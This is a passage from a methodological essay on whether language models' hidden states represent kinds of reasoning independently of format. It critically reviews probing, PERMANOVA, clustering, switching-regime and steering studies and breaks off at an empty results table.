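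If accuracy stays well above 33.3% when the format and topic change, the probe has detected a difference between the kinds of problem that doesn't depend on either. If accuracy falls to chance only on new templates, the probe was probably relying on format, as Devbunova's first probe did.

### Dividing distances among the factors

Probes measure whether a label can be read from the hidden states. Researchers can use a method now usually called PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance) to measure how much of the states' overall arrangement each factor accounts for. Anderson (2001) introduced it in *A new method for non-parametric multivariate analysis of variance* to compare communities of species, but it works for any set of points with distances between them.

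With this method, a researcher can divide up the variation using only the distances between pairs of points. This works because, for any group of points, the sum of the squared distances to the group's centre equals the sum of the squared distances between all pairs, divided by the number of points.

Suppose there are *a* formats, *b* kinds of reasoning and *n* prompts in each cell, so that *N* = *abn*. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the distance between the hidden states for prompts *i* and *j*. Then

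- SS(total) = (1/*N*) Σ *d*ᵢⱼ², over all pairs
- SS(format) = SS(total) − (1/*bn*) Σ *d*ᵢⱼ², over pairs with the same format
- SS(reasoning) = SS(total) − (1/*an*) Σ *d*ᵢⱼ², over pairs with the same kind of reasoning
- SS(residual) = (1/*n*) Σ *d*ᵢⱼ², over pairs in the same cell
- SS(interaction) = SS(total) − SS(format) − SS(reasoning) − SS(residual)

SS stands for sum of squares. Dividing SS(reasoning) by SS(total) gives the share of the variance that reasoning explains. The interaction measures how far the differences between kinds of reasoning change from one format to another. To test whether reasoning has any effect, Anderson compares its sum of squares with the residual:

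*F* = [SS(reasoning) / (*b* − 1)] / [SS(residual) / (*N* − *ab*)]

The p-value again comes from shuffling the labels, and the real *F* counts as one of the shuffles.

These formulas assume equal numbers of prompts in every cell. With unequal numbers, the factors overlap and the order in which they are entered affects the result, so *Extension of PERMANOVA to Testing the Mediation Effect of the Microbiome* recommends entering confounds first. Anderson also warns that the test can detect a difference in the groups' spread even when their centres are the same, so a significant result might only mean that the abductive problems were more varied than the deductive ones.

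### Which labels to shuffle

In the crossed baker and umbrella data, the researcher should shuffle the labels "arithmetic" and "commonsense" only among prompts with the same layout, treating each layout as a block. This keeps SS(format) constant, so differences between layouts cannot affect the comparison. Anderson and ter Braak (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Multi-Factorial Analysis of Variance*, show that shuffling within blocks gives exactly the intended rate of false positives if there is no interaction. In their simulations, however, it was less likely to detect real effects than an approximate method that first subtracts the block averages.

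The 600-prompt design needs a different procedure because the four versions of a problem are not independent, and treating them as 600 separate observations would exaggerate the evidence. When shuffling labels, the researcher should move all four versions together and exchange labels only between problems on the same topic. *Multi-level block permutation* (2015), a paper on brain imaging, describes these two restrictions as exchanging whole blocks and shuffling within them.

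To draw conclusions about templates in general and not just the ones in the study, Anderson and ter Braak divide by the interaction instead of the residual, so an effect counts only if it is large compared with how much it varies between templates. A further difficulty is that the test then shuffles whole cells, and there are few of them.

With two kinds of reasoning and four templates, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to arrange the labels. Swapping the two labels everywhere leaves *F* unchanged, so only eight arrangements are distinct, and the p-value cannot be lower than 1/8. Getting below the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least six templates, however many prompts each one contains.

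### Why a plot can show only format

A factor can explain very little variance and still be easy to read from the hidden states. Suppose there are two formats and two kinds of reasoning, with 100 prompts in each of the four combinations. Format moves each hidden state to +5 or −5 along one axis, and reasoning moves it to +1 or −1 along a perpendicular axis. The variance is 5² = 25 from format and 1² = 1 from reasoning. Everything else adds a variance of 24, so the total is 50.

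| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 25 | 50% |
| Reasoning | 1 | 2% |
| Everything else | 24 | 48% |

A plot of these states would show two groups, one for each format. Two prompts from the same cell are typically about 6.9 units apart. The distance rises to 7.2 if they differ only in reasoning and to 12.2 if they differ only in format. PCA would probably drop the reasoning axis. If almost all of the remaining variance is spread evenly over ten other axes, each has a variance of about 2.4, and the reasoning axis ranks twelfth.

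Now suppose that the noise along the reasoning axis has a standard deviation of 0.25. A probe that checks whether a state is above or below zero on this axis has a margin of four standard deviations on either side, so it would make about three mistakes in 100,000 prompts. As with the impostor data, the probe can ignore the other directions.

PERMANOVA would also detect the effect. Ignoring sampling variation, SS(reasoning) is 400 × 1 = 400 and SS(residual) is 400 × 24 = 9,600, so *F* is about 16.5. Shuffling the labels would give an *F* of about 1 on average.

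In this example, a plot coloured by reasoning would look like an even mixture, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the distinction. Someone who saw only the probe's accuracy might make the opposite mistake and say that the hidden states are organised by reasoning, although format accounts for 25 times as much variance. A paper should report both the probe's accuracy and reasoning's share of the variance.

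### The same reasoning in several forms

Real hidden states can follow this pattern. For *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 324 short texts covering 18 concepts, such as modular arithmetic and the inference rule modus ponens. Each concept had three examples, each written in six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. For each text, they recorded the hidden state at the last token in five models.

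Form influenced the distances between texts much more than concept did. The rank correlation of distance with a difference in form was between 0.43 and 0.53 across the models, compared with 0.10 to 0.20 for a difference in concept. A t-SNE plot of one model's states also showed them grouped by form. Yet probes trained to name the concept in one form and tested in another were right 33% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

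This is good evidence that something about the texts stays the same when the form changes, but it may not be the kind of reasoning. The same three examples appear in every form, so a probe could recognise a problem by its numbers. If the English version is about the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, the Python version probably contains those numbers too. The text also sometimes names the concept, as in the Python function "modus_ponens". The probe could not rely on these clues if it were tested on new examples in a new form, with neutral function names.

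Yuan and Su also used the concept labels to find ten directions along which the concepts' average states differ most. In a t-SNE plot of the states along those directions, the texts grouped by concept instead of form. A projection chosen this way is likely to show some grouping, so they repeated the analysis on concepts they had not used to choose the directions. With three concepts held out, the probe was right 38.2% of the time for GPT-2 XL. The paper gives chance as 5.6%, but chance was 33.3% if the probe only had to choose among the three held-out concepts. The result with nine held out is more convincing, because accuracy was 29.1% and chance would be 11.1% on the same assumption.

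The result can also depend on which part of the model researchers examine. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested each of seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. They studied attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. The outputs of the heads that contributed most to correct answers grouped by format, and outputs for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open and multiple-choice questions. The outputs of a second set of heads, in similar layers, grouped mainly by relation. The researchers had selected these heads for that property, so the grouping is unsurprising, but it does show that such heads exist.

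In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how hidden states change during an argument. They had GPT-5 write arguments with 30 logical structures on 20 topics in four languages, and averaged the final-layer states over each step. They then compared arguments that shared a logical structure, a topic or a language. The table gives the average similarity for Qwen3 0.6B.

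| What they compared | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of the steps | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Changes from one step to the next | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature of the path | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

A plot of positions would mainly show language. Logic matters more for the changes between steps, and much more for the path's curvature, or how sharply it bends. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the order of the steps, the similarities for the changes between steps and for curvature fell to between 0.02 and 0.04, while those for positions barely changed. They conclude that the models have internalised logical structure "beyond surface form".

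The crossed design rules out topic and language as explanations, but the shuffling does not rule out every surface feature. Arguments with the same structure were rewritten from the same template, so their long and short sentences, and words such as "if" and "therefore", probably come in the same order. These features could bend the paths in similar ways, and shuffling the steps would destroy that similarity too. A stronger control would vary the length and wording of the steps while keeping their logic and order.

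### When a new format changes the task

Some kinds of reasoning change when the format of the problem changes. If an induction problem lists four possible rules, the model can check each one against the examples, which is closer to deduction. αNLI tests abduction by having the model choose an explanation, and an open-ended version would require the model to think of one instead.

Even the baker question may not require the model to work out how many rolls are left. All the numbers in the question are even, so the answer has to be even. If the options are 65, 66, 67, 69 and 71, the model can choose 66 because it is the only even option.

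Some of Yuan and Su's examples differ in meaning across the six forms, which they describe as exactly equivalent. In the English version of modus ponens, rain makes the ground wet, it is raining, and the ground is therefore wet. The Python version is a function that returns one input if the other is true, with no reference to rain or the ground. A difference between the two hidden states could come from the missing content as well as from the programming language.

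Devbunova had the same difficulty and rewrote only the user requests that suited a benchmark format. This was sensible, but those requests were probably more like quiz questions than the others even before they were rewritten.

Changing the format may also change how the model reasons, which makes a failed transfer hard to interpret. If a probe for induction works on open questions but fails on multiple-choice ones, the model may represent induction differently in the two formats, or it may not be using induction on the multiple-choice questions. A large interaction in PERMANOVA is ambiguous in the same way. Reading the model's written solutions in each cell would help, though they may not show everything the model computed.

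The safest course is to leave the unnatural cells empty and compare kinds of reasoning only within formats that suit them all. The conclusion then applies only to those formats, and the deductive and abductive problems will still differ in content. However, some problems can be solved in more than one way, so researchers can change the method while keeping the problem the same.

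## Changing the method while keeping the problem

The baker question can be solved in more than one way. A model can multiply 12 trays by 8 rolls and subtract the 30 sold. It can also count by trays. Selling 30 rolls empties three trays and takes six rolls from a fourth, which leaves eight full trays and two loose rolls. Both methods give 66. Because the question is the same, its topic, difficulty, layout and source can't explain any difference in hidden states between the two solutions.

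Even when the problem stays the same, differences in hidden states could come from the wording rather than the method. In an ordinary transformer, the text determines the hidden states, so two runs have identical states up to the first token where their texts differ. (Huginn is an exception because it starts from random noise.) To get a different method, a researcher has to change the instructions or let the model write different solutions, and both change the wording. A good experiment therefore also needs texts that differ in wording but not in method.

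### Do solutions group by topic or by approach?

*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* reports the most extensive experiment of this kind. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues gave 3,800 mathematics problems from five sources to eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They tested whether the models' internal activity groups solutions by topic, such as geometry, or by approach, such as listing every case or isolating one variable.

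They did not cluster hidden states directly. Each model wrote a solution, and the researchers then ran the same text through the model again. For each component of the network that they recorded, they computed three numbers over the tokens of the reasoning:

- the average absolute size of its activations
- the root-mean-square size of its activations
- the average absolute size multiplied by a gradient, which measures how strongly the component's parameters affect the probability the model gives its own solution

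Together these numbers form the solution's signature. A signature records how active each component was but not the direction of its output, so it leaves out most of what a hidden state contains.

The researchers reduced the signatures to 20 dimensions and ran K-means separately for each of the 40 combinations of model and source. Each time, they used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, from 5 to 12. This gave 225 clusters in total, with an average silhouette score of 0.204.

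In all 40 combinations, the clusters scored higher than each of 200 random partitions with the same group sizes. This is weak evidence, because K-means beats random partitions even on a single cloud of points. Clusters based on the solutions' wording also outscored every random partition in all 40 combinations.

The number of clusters is doubtful too. For the competition problems in MATH, the search chose five clusters for all eight models. Five was the smallest number allowed, so a search that started at two might have chosen fewer.

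The comparison with topics is more informative. Goudarzi and colleagues called a cluster topic-pure if more than 70% of its solutions had the same topic label. Only 36.9% of the signature clusters were topic-pure, compared with 81.8% of the clusters based on the solutions' text.

GSM8K has only one topic label, so all 43 of its clusters are necessarily topic-pure. This makes the signatures look more topical than they are, which works against the paper's claim. Without GSM8K, the share of topic-pure clusters falls to 22.0%, and in the two competition sources 1 of 86 clusters is topic-pure.

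The signatures therefore don't group mainly by topic label, but they may group by something other than approach. Solutions also differ in length, difficulty and amount of notation. Length could affect the signatures directly, because the gradient comes from an average over tokens, and token contributions that point in different directions partly cancel. If the contributions pointed in unrelated directions, a solution four times as long would have a gradient about half the size. None of the paper's tests holds length fixed.

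### What the judges compared

Goudarzi and colleagues had two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster and decide whether at least four followed the same specific approach. A description that only repeated the topic did not count. Claude found a shared approach in 82% of the clusters and GPT in 77%. The figures were 6% and 11% for sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters for the same model and source.

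This difference is large, but the two kinds of set were not comparable. The real sets came from the centres of clusters, so their members were unusually similar, while the control sets were random. Five solutions that are close by almost any measure of similarity would probably share an approach more often than five random ones.

The judges never rated the clusters based on the solutions' text, which are the obvious comparison. If the solutions at the centres of those clusters shared an approach just as often, the judges' results would not favour the signatures over the text. The judges also rated each cluster from only its five most typical solutions, or 1,125 of the 30,400 in all. Because the silhouette scores are so low, many of the other solutions may lie almost as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own.

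One of the paper's examples suggests that the judges could be generous. The example is a GSM8K cluster described as solutions that calculate several quantities by multiplication or division, then combine them in a final step. But one of the five problems is to find the total number of pictures that three people drew, which needs only addition. Another is to work out one player's free throws from another's, which involves no final combination. The baker question would fit the description better than either, and so would much of school arithmetic.

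The other example is more impressive. Its five competition problems come from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory, so they can't have been grouped by topic. Most of the solutions turn the conditions into equations and eliminate variables, although that description would fit much of competition mathematics.

### Requested approaches and paraphrases

The researchers' third test varies the method but keeps the problem the same. For 50 problems, they wrote two paraphrases each and a total of 130 prompts that asked for particular valid approaches, an average of 2.6 per problem. Each model solved all 280 versions, including the originals, and the researchers clustered the signatures.

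The requested approaches fell into at least two clusters for 60% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model. Between 48% and 84% of the paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as the original prompt. The paper treats the result as confirmed for seven of the eight models.

These percentages are not directly comparable. A problem counts as shifted if any two of its requested approaches land in different clusters, so each extra approach gives it another chance to count as shifted. By contrast, the researchers compared each paraphrase only with the original.

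Suppose that asking for an approach had no more effect than paraphrasing. Each version would stay in the original's cluster with probability *p*, and otherwise move at random to one of the others. If *m* versions moved independently among *k* clusters, the chance that they would not all land together is

1 − *p*ᵐ − (1 − *p*)ᵐ / (*k* − 1)ᵐ⁻¹

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 72% of paraphrases stayed in the same cluster. With five clusters, we would expect paraphrasing alone to cause a shift in about 46% of problems with two versions and 63% of problems with three. The observed figure was 64%, barely above the higher estimate. For Ministral-8B, 82% of paraphrases stayed, so we would expect a shift in 32% to 45% of problems. The observed figure was 94%, far more than paraphrasing would explain.

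Independence is only a rough assumption. Some problems probably lie near the boundary between two clusters, so all their versions are unstable, while others rarely change cluster. This variation would lower the expected figures.

We can also check this from the published numbers without this assumption. We treat the original and its two paraphrases as three versions of one problem and count the problems with at least one paraphrase that moved. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 28 of the 100 paraphrases moved. If they moved in pairs, they affected 14 of the 50 problems, or 28%. If each belonged to a different problem, they affected 28 problems, or 56%. The table gives both percentages for every model.

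| Model | Paraphrases that stayed | Expected shift if independent | Possible shift for original and paraphrases | Observed shift for requested approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 | 46–63 | 28–56 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 | 29–41 | 16–32 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78 | 38–52 | 22–44 | 60 |
| Ministral-8B | 82 | 32–45 | 18–36 | 94 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 70–88 | 52–100 | 96 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 | 41–56 | 24–48 | 68 |
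| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70 | 49–66 | 30–60 | 84 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72 | 46–63 | 28–56 | 78 |

In seven models, the requested approaches shifted more problems than the original and its paraphrases could have. The margin is only four problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B but substantial for most of the others. Asking for an approach therefore seems to move solutions between clusters more than paraphrasing does.

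Meeting the paper's criteria would not have established this. The criteria required that at least 50% of problems show a shift and that at least 70% of paraphrases stay. If exactly 70% stayed, independent movement alone would produce a shift in 49% to 66% of problems.

Asking for a particular approach also changes the solution's text, probably far more than paraphrasing the question does. If a prompt asks the model to list every case, the solution becomes a list, and the signature comes from the tokens of that list. A better control would keep the approach and change the style, for example by asking for the same calculation in short equations or in full sentences. If changing the style moved solutions between clusters as often as changing the approach did, the clusters would probably reflect how the solutions are written. The researchers could also repeat the test on clusters based on the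 solutions' text.

### Separating the method from the words

One way to exclude the solution's text is to read the hidden states before the model has written anything. *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions in two versions that differed only in the instruction, which was either to choose the correct option or to eliminate the incorrect ones. The researchers padded the instructions to equal length and ended every prompt with a new token that had no learned meaning, then recorded the hidden state at that token.

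In PCA plots for Qwen-2.5-7B, the states for the two instructions were mixed at layer 1, clearly separate at layer 11 and less so at layer 27. Shuffling the instruction labels gave consistently low separation, so the analysis alone did not produce the separation seen with the real labels.

The states could still differ because the instructions contain different words, which the final token can attend to. The instructions also require different outputs. A model could find the correct option in the same way both times, then report either that option or the remaining ones. Its states would have to differ depending on which it reports, even though the reasoning was the same.

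Gao and colleagues chose these instructions to limit such problems. In preliminary tests, they also tried prompts in Chinese and English, and prompts asking for a direct answer or for explicit reasoning. A classifier could tell the languages apart at nearly every depth, plausibly because their words and grammar differ throughout. They acknowledge that, even with the final instructions, the states may contain more than the intended difference. Writing each instruction in many ways, then testing a probe on wordings left out of its training, would reduce this doubt.

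In *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) trained models on six kinds of task, including sorting and finding a path through a grid, using solutions that followed several valid procedures. The models could then solve the same problem in different ways without being told which to use, and a program could identify which procedure a model had used from its written steps.

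Linear probes could often identify the procedure from the hidden states, especially at positions where the text contained steps specific to that procedure. We would expect this if the probes detected the written steps. They could also have detected a more abstract representation of the procedure, and these results can't distinguish the two.

Altabaa and Lafferty also distinguish two requirements. Different strategies should be separate for a single problem, and the same strategy should look the same across problems. The shift rate of Goudarzi and colleagues measures only separation. Asking the model for a list of cases could move one problem from cluster 1 to cluster 3 and another from cluster 3 to cluster 1, and both shifts would count in favour of the hypothesis.

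Strategies can separate within each task without having a common representation across tasks. Altabaa and Lafferty trained an extra input, separate from the original hidden states, to control which strategy a model used. When they trained it on all six kinds of task together, a linear classifier could identify the strategy from this input only if it was also given the task, because the same region of values stood for different strategies in different tasks. There was little reason for a shared code to develop, since the tasks used different procedures.

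### Why recurrence across datasets matters

A reasoning regime has to recur across problems, and finding it across datasets would also help answer the objection that the clusters reflect the source of the problems. In the study of deduction, induction and abduction, each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so nobody could separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the source. If the same four groups of states appeared in solutions to both GSM8K and a science benchmark, the source couldn't explain the differences between the groups, because each source would contain all four.

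Clusters may recur across datasets because the solutions share features other than their reasoning. Solutions in most datasets begin by restating the question and end by giving an answer, and stock phrases such as "let me check" appear in every dataset. The clusters that Yu and colleagues called modes of reasoning had almost the same average positions on every benchmark, probably because they mainly reflected how much text the model had written.

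A property that recurs in hidden states across tasks may reflect success rather than a shared method. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probes detected whether a state would lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. They usually did better than guessing on tasks they had not been trained on, but quite different methods could produce states that lead to the right answer.

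### A switching model of reasoning

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* contains the most direct test of recurrence. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues compared base models with versions further trained in reasoning. Their main comparisons were between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and versions of them trained on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models solved problems from GSM8K, SVAMP, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects.

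The researchers took one hidden state per sentence and used a small neural network, the encoder, to compress it into a shorter vector *z*. They then fitted a switching model, in which each regime *s* has its own linear rule for predicting the next sentence's vector:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₛ*z*ₜ + *b*ₛ + noise

A transition matrix *T* gives the probability *T*ᵢⱼ that the model moves from regime *i* to regime *j* between one sentence and the next. A regime is persistent if *T*ᵢᵢ is high, meaning the model tends to stay in it for several sentences. A persistent regime is narrower than a method for solving a problem, since one solution can pass through several regimes.

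In the permutation test described earlier, predictions became much worse when the researchers shuffled which regime used which rule, so the rules are not interchangeable. But rules fitted to different parts of a smooth curve would not be interchangeable either. The method also assigns regimes using the whole solution, including the next vector that the rule is supposed to predict, so it matches each rule to sentences that the rule predicts well. And since the researchers shuffled the rules only in the fitted model, we can't infer from this test what would happen if someone altered the language model's own states.

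The regimes are related to the roles that sentences play in the reasoning. The researchers had another language model label each sentence with a stage of reasoning, such as planning or checking. For the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, one regime contained 78% of the sentences about uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. To interpret these figures, we would also need to know what share of all sentences fell in that regime. Sentences about uncertainty also tend to use distinctive words, so the regimes could partly reflect vocabulary.

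### Do the same regimes recur?

To test recurrence, Harrasse and colleagues trained an encoder on GSM8K and applied it unchanged to the other three datasets. They fitted a separate switching model with four regimes to each dataset, matched up the regimes and compared the results in three ways. The similarity between transition matrices was

*S* = 1 − ‖*T*₁ − *T*₂‖ / √(2*K*)

where *K* is the number of regimes and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro, every pair scored at least 0.85. Agreement with MATH-500 was weaker, and the researchers suggest that its longer and more complex solutions need a richer set of regimes.

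Most of the reported similarity of 0.85 could come from persistence alone, because any two sets of persistent regimes have similar transition matrices. Suppose every regime in both datasets continues with probability 0.8, and otherwise the model moves to one of the other three. The two matrices then have the same diagonal, and *S* cannot be lower than 0.8, whatever the order of the regimes. If the remaining 0.2 is divided at random among the other regimes, two unrelated matrices typically score about 0.92.

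The researchers also compared each regime's average position in the encoder's space between datasets, after rotating one dataset's positions to fit the other's as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.76 among the same three datasets. However, four vectors at right angles to one another can be rotated to match any other four such vectors exactly. The encoder was the same for every dataset, so the researchers could have compared the positions without rotating them, which would have been a stricter test of whether the regimes lie in the same places.

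Their third comparison is the most convincing. They took rules fitted on one dataset and applied them to another. For transfers among GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro, these rules predicted the vectors better than a single linear rule did. GSM8K and SVAMP are both school arithmetic, so transfer to MMLU-Pro is stronger evidence than transfer between those two.

This makes it unlikely that the rules depend entirely on one dataset. But the rules would also transfer if all the datasets shared a smooth curve or a pattern of opening, middle and closing sentences. To test this, the researchers could compare the regimes with a model given only each sentence's position and length.

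### How much persistence did training add?

The averages for the main comparisons do not show a general rise in persistence. The researchers chose the number of regimes separately for each run, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The table shows the effective number of regimes, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, and the average probability of staying in the same regime. It also shows the total variation distance, which measures how far the transition probabilities are from uniform.

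| Model | Version | Effective regimes | Staying probability | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Base | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B | Reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Base | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | Base | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Persistence rose clearly in Llama but hardly changed in the two Qwen models. The distance from uniform rose in all three. Harrasse and colleagues treat this as their most consistent evidence that reasoning training produces "more differentiated transition structure".

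But the distance gives almost no information beyond the other two columns. With *K* regimes and a staying probability *p*, it equals *p* − 1/*K* as long as no single move to another regime has a probability above 1/*K*. If *K* is the effective number of regimes, this formula matches every distance in the table to within 0.02. For the Qwen models, the rise in distance comes almost entirely from the larger number of regimes, so it is no evidence that the regimes follow one another in a more definite order.

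In several later tests, the researchers fixed the number of regimes at five for every model, and the differences in persistence became much larger. On GSM8K problems that both versions of Qwen-14B solved, the staying probability was 0.71 for the base version and 0.90 for the reasoning version. Regimes lasted an average of 2.86 sentences in the base version and 8.65 in the reasoning version. The reasoning version's higher accuracy cannot explain the difference, because the comparison includes only problems that both versions solved.

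The fixed number of regimes might explain part of it. The researchers prove that a switching model with more regimes than the data needs can split one regime into copies with the same rule. Moving between these copies lowers the measured persistence without worsening the fit. The base versions of both Qwen models effectively used about three regimes when the number wasn't fixed, so fitting five could have made them look less persistent than they are.

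Reasoning models also tend to write much longer solutions. If both versions go through the same phases but the reasoning version spends more sentences on each, its persistence per sentence will be higher. Measuring persistence as a share of the solution's length would help to show whether length explains the difference.

### Could the encoder create persistence?

The encoder is another possible source of persistence. It uses CEBRA, which Schneider, Lee and Mathis developed for recordings of brain activity (*Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, 2022). CEBRA trains a network to place chosen pairs of points close together and other points farther apart. Researchers can choose the pairs by time or by a label, such as an animal's position, and their choice shapes the resulting space.

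Harrasse and colleagues paired each sentence with its neighbours in the same solution, so the encoder learned to put consecutive sentences close together. These sentences will then often fall into the same regime, which means training could produce persistence that is weak or absent in the original hidden states.

Schneider and colleagues shuffled the labels before training to test whether the method would create structure from meaningless labels. When the labels were a rat's true position and direction on a track, they could decode its position with a median error of 5.8 cm. When the labels were shuffled, the embedding had no clear structure and the error was 44.7 cm.

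Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the order of the sentences only after training the encoder. For the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the average length of a regime fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04. In every setting they tested, the switching model also became worse than a single linear rule. But both changes would occur even if the persistence came from the encoder placing neighbouring sentences together, because shuffling would still break up the runs.

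The remaining run length of 3.04 sentences is longer than the average of 1.25 expected if five equally common regimes occurred in random order. This suggests that sentences from the same solution often share a regime whatever their order, although one very common regime could have the same effect. Regimes may therefore partly reflect which problem the model is solving.

As a more direct control for the encoder, the researchers retrained it on pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same solution. With five regimes, the average staying probability across the 12 combinations of model and dataset fell from 0.66 to 0.58 for base versions, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 for reasoning versions. The reasoning version was still more persistent in every combination, although by only 0.01 for Qwen-14B on MATH-500.

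Training on neighbouring sentences is therefore not the main source of the difference between the versions. But the sentences in each new pair still came from the same solution, so the encoder learned to place each solution's sentences in one region. This could also produce persistence, since a solution confined to a small region has fewer chances to change regime.

Replacing the encoder with PCA removes both effects, because PCA ignores the order of the sentences and which solution they came from. Persistence was markedly lower with PCA, but the researchers report that the base and reasoning versions still differed in the same general way. The encoder therefore probably explains some of the high persistence, but not all of the difference between the versions. The researchers argue that CEBRA is better because its regimes are more persistent and better separated, but we would also expect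 this if the encoder had created some of the persistence.

Another check would be to subtract each solution's average hidden state before running PCA. Any persistence that remained could not come from a fixed difference between problems. But the subtraction would also weaken any regime that lasts for a whole solution, as a method for solving the baker question might, so it would be hard to interpret the result if the persistence disappeared.

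## Whether the model uses the structure

Even if a regime recurs across datasets and remains after every control for wording and length, the model's later computation may not depend on it. The fourth premise, Use, requires that it does. Researchers cannot test this by observation alone, so they have to change the hidden states and see what happens to the output.

### Information that no later layer reads

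Take a hidden state with only three entries, (*a*, *b*, *c*). It is (1, 0, 1) for every arithmetic question and (−1, 0, −1) for every commonsense question. The rest of the model computes

*y* = 2*b* + *c*

and starts a calculation if *y* is positive, or compares the answer options if *y* is negative. The baker question gives *y* = 1 and the umbrella question gives *y* = −1.

A linear probe could classify the questions perfectly from *a* alone or from *c* alone, and a plot of *a* against *c* would show two tight clusters. But only *c* affects what the model does next. Setting *a* to zero or to 1,000 would leave *y* unchanged.

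The entry *b*, by contrast, is always zero, so a probe can learn nothing from it, but the model would respond strongly if it changed. Real models may well have directions like this, because training only shapes how later layers respond to states that actually occur.

### Three ways to intervene

Let *h* be a hidden state, *μ* the average hidden state and *v* a direction of length 1. Researchers mainly use three interventions.

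- Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving *h* + *αv*.
- Ablation moves every state to the average position along the direction, giving *h* − (*v*·(*h* − *μ*))*v*.
- Activation patching takes the hidden state *h*′ from the model's run on one question and puts it into the run on another. Researchers can replace the whole state, or only its position along one direction, giving *h* + (*v*·(*h*′ − *h*))*v*.

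The table shows *y* for the baker question after an intervention on a single entry. Without any intervention, *y* is 1.

| Intervention | On *a* | On *b* | On *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by −2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Ablation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patching from the umbrella question | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Intervening on *a* never changes *y*, and intervening on *c* always does. For *b*, the methods give different results. Steering along *b* reverses the model's behaviour, even though *b* is the same for every question and so cannot help the model tell questions apart. Successful steering therefore shows only that later layers respond to a direction. Ablation and patching come closer to showing that the model relies on the values that normally occur along that direction.

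An ablation that has no effect is also ambiguous. If a fourth entry held a copy of *c* and the model could use either, ablating *c* alone would change nothing.

### What the interventions need for comparison

Almost any large change to the hidden states will change the output. Researchers who steer a model therefore need to try random directions of the same size, as Sahoo and colleagues did in their small test on deduction, induction and abduction. This control can still be too weak, because in 1,000 dimensions a random direction typically has only about 3% of its length along any given direction, so it may barely touch the few directions that affect the output. A stricter control is to group the same sentences differently, such as into long and short ones, and steer with the difference between those groups, scaled to the size of the original steering vector.

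The equivalent for ablation is a sham ablation, which removes a different set of directions with the same number of dimensions and about the same variance. Patching needs a similar control, such as a patch along random directions.

The effect should also be specific. If a direction is supposed to control how often a model checks its work, steering along it should change the amount of checking without changing the arithmetic within each step. The text also has to remain fluent, because steering that reduces the output to gibberish would stop the checking too.

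### Steering away from reflection

Some reasoning models spend much of their output rechecking steps or trying other approaches. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits these models' output into steps at the blank lines and sorts them by keyword. A step counts as reflection if it begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "let me check", and as transition if it begins with "Alternatively" or mentions another approach. All other steps count as execution.

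They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on MATH-500 and used t-SNE to plot the hidden states at the blank lines. The three types of step were hard to tell apart in the early layers. At layer 20, execution steps hardly overlapped with the other two types, which lay closer to each other.

The paper does not make clear whether each blank line comes before or after the step it represents. If it comes before, the model is about to write the step's first word, and this plot may only separate states that predict "Wait" or "Alternatively" from states that predict something else.

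Chen and colleagues then tested whether the difference matters. From the model's solutions to 1,000 training problems, they computed the steering vector

*S* = (average state for execution) − (average state for reflection and transition)

and added it to the hidden state at every blank line as the model wrote. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 78.0% and the average solution became 30% shorter. The same vector raised accuracy on GSM8K from 74.1% to 82.0% while halving the length, and on programming problems from 18.5% to 28.5%.

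These figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. The paper's appendix reports the same test with sampling, which picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. In *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also ran SEAL as a baseline for their method. The table gives all the MATH-500 results for the 1.5B model and the related 7B model.

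| Model | Test | Accuracy without SEAL (%) | Accuracy with SEAL (%) | Tokens without SEAL | Tokens with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
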